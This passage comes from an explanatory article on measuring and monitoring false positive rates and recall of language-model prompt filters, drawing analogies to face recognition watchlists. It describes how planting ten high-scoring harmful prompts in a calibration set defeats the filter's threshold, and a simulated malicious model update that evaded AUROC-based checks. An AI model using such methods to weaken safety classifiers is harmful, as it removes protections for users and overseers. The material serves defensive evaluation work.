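Shire and Kim tested the stored-prompt approach by recalculating the threshold from 1,000 benign prompts after each update in the first group. This brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target but did not always restore recall. In the worst case, recall ended at 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. They also cite concurrent research in which recalculating the threshold worked only if the benign prompts came from the same population as those used to set the original threshold.

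Attackers should not be able to add to the calibration set. When ten of the 1,000 stored prompts were high-scoring harmful ones, the recalculated threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The ten used up the 1% allowance, which pushed the threshold above every benign prompt's score. A stricter target makes this easier. In the earlier conformal example, with 9,999 queries and a 0.1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so ten planted prompts could determine it. An operator who takes calibration queries from live traffic should have somebody read the highest-scoring ones.

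### Monitoring between recalibrations

An operator can keep a fixed set of benign queries and run it after every change to the filter. Since the queries stay the same, any new flag results from the change. If the filter flagged 10 of 10,000 queries before a list release and flags 20 after it, the release has raised the false positive rate by 0.10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.18.

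Across 156 tests at different layers of the language models, Shire and Kim found that counting flagged prompts in this way detected 93.6% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC detected 1.9%. Counting also raised an alarm in 11.4% of the other cases.

The fixed set cannot reveal a change in traffic, so the operator can also track the share of live queries that the filter flags. When few queries should be flagged, this share is close to the false positive rate. A service with a million queries a day and a rate of 0.1% gets about 1,000 flags a day. If the flags are independent, that count typically varies by chance by about 30 in either direction. A rise to 1,100 would stand out within a day, although one busy user or automated program could also cause it.

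If the flag rate rises on both the fixed set and live traffic, the filter has probably changed. If it rises only on live traffic, either benign traffic has changed or an attack is under way, and reviewing a random sample of the flagged queries will show which.

Recall needs its own checks. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British police forces, describes a "Blue Watchlist" of officers or staff who walk past the cameras so that the force can count how many the system recognizes. The equivalent for a prompt filter is a secret set of reworded attacks. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and reduced detection in one category of harm. In three of five attempts, neither the AUROC rule nor a check on benign scores detected the attack. A set of labelled harmful prompts from the targeted categories did, although Shire and Kim designed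 this check after seeing the attack's results, and nobody tried to evade it.

### What a published result should state

In their NIST face recognition report, Grother and colleagues write the per-query false positive rate as FPIR(N, T), where N is the number of people enrolled and T is the threshold. A filter's false positive rate likewise depends on both the length of its list and its threshold. ISO/IEC uses the same notation and requires testers to report the number of enrolled references and the thresholds. It also requires them to estimate the uncertainty of their results, but reporting that estimate is optional.

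Good reporting can be brief, as in a NIST results card for an iris recognition algorithm, updated in May 2026. With 500,000 people enrolled and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the algorithm missed 0.61% of searches for enrolled people when it used both eyes. The card also gives a 90% margin of 0.07 percentage points and names the dataset.

The College of Policing's guidance for British police is less precise. It defines the false alert rate as the share of people passing the camera who cause a false alert, and says it should be 0.1% or less in most situations. This definition does not include the size of the watchlist. The guidance says the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass and, "to a lesser extent", on the size of the watchlist. Under the binomial formula, doubling either one doubles the number of false alerts while the rate is low. The rate itself depends on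 the size of the watchlist but not on the size of the crowd.

Watchlist size can decide whether a force meets the 0.1% standard. Greater Manchester Police used watchlists of 9,233 and 2,734 entries on consecutive days. If a system's false alert rate were 0.1% with the shorter list and rose in proportion to list length, it would be 0.34% with the longer one. The guidance sensibly tells forces not to rely on NIST's figures alone and to measure accuracy on realistic data from their own operations, but the result holds only for the watchlist used.

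A published rate should also specify its unit, such as per image or per face. Kasım and colleagues divide false identifications by the number of images. Their test images average 2.8 faces each, so the rate per image could be almost three times the rate per face.

A complete result for a prompt filter could fit in two sentences: "With blocklist version 48 (1,204,000 entries), embedding model version 3 and a threshold of 0.79, the filter flagged 12 of 20,000 benign prompts drawn at random from October's traffic, one per user. The per-query false positive rate is 0.06% (95% interval: 0.03% to 0.10%)." A third sentence could give the rate for difficult material.

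Organizations that cannot publish their blocklists can still identify the version they tested. Apple planned to publish a root hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list, for the database in each version of its operating systems. Outside auditors could have used the hash to confirm which list a phone was using without seeing its entries. Apple also planned to publish the number of matches required before it could examine an account, but not the false positive rate for each new version. An operator could publish that rate beside the hash.
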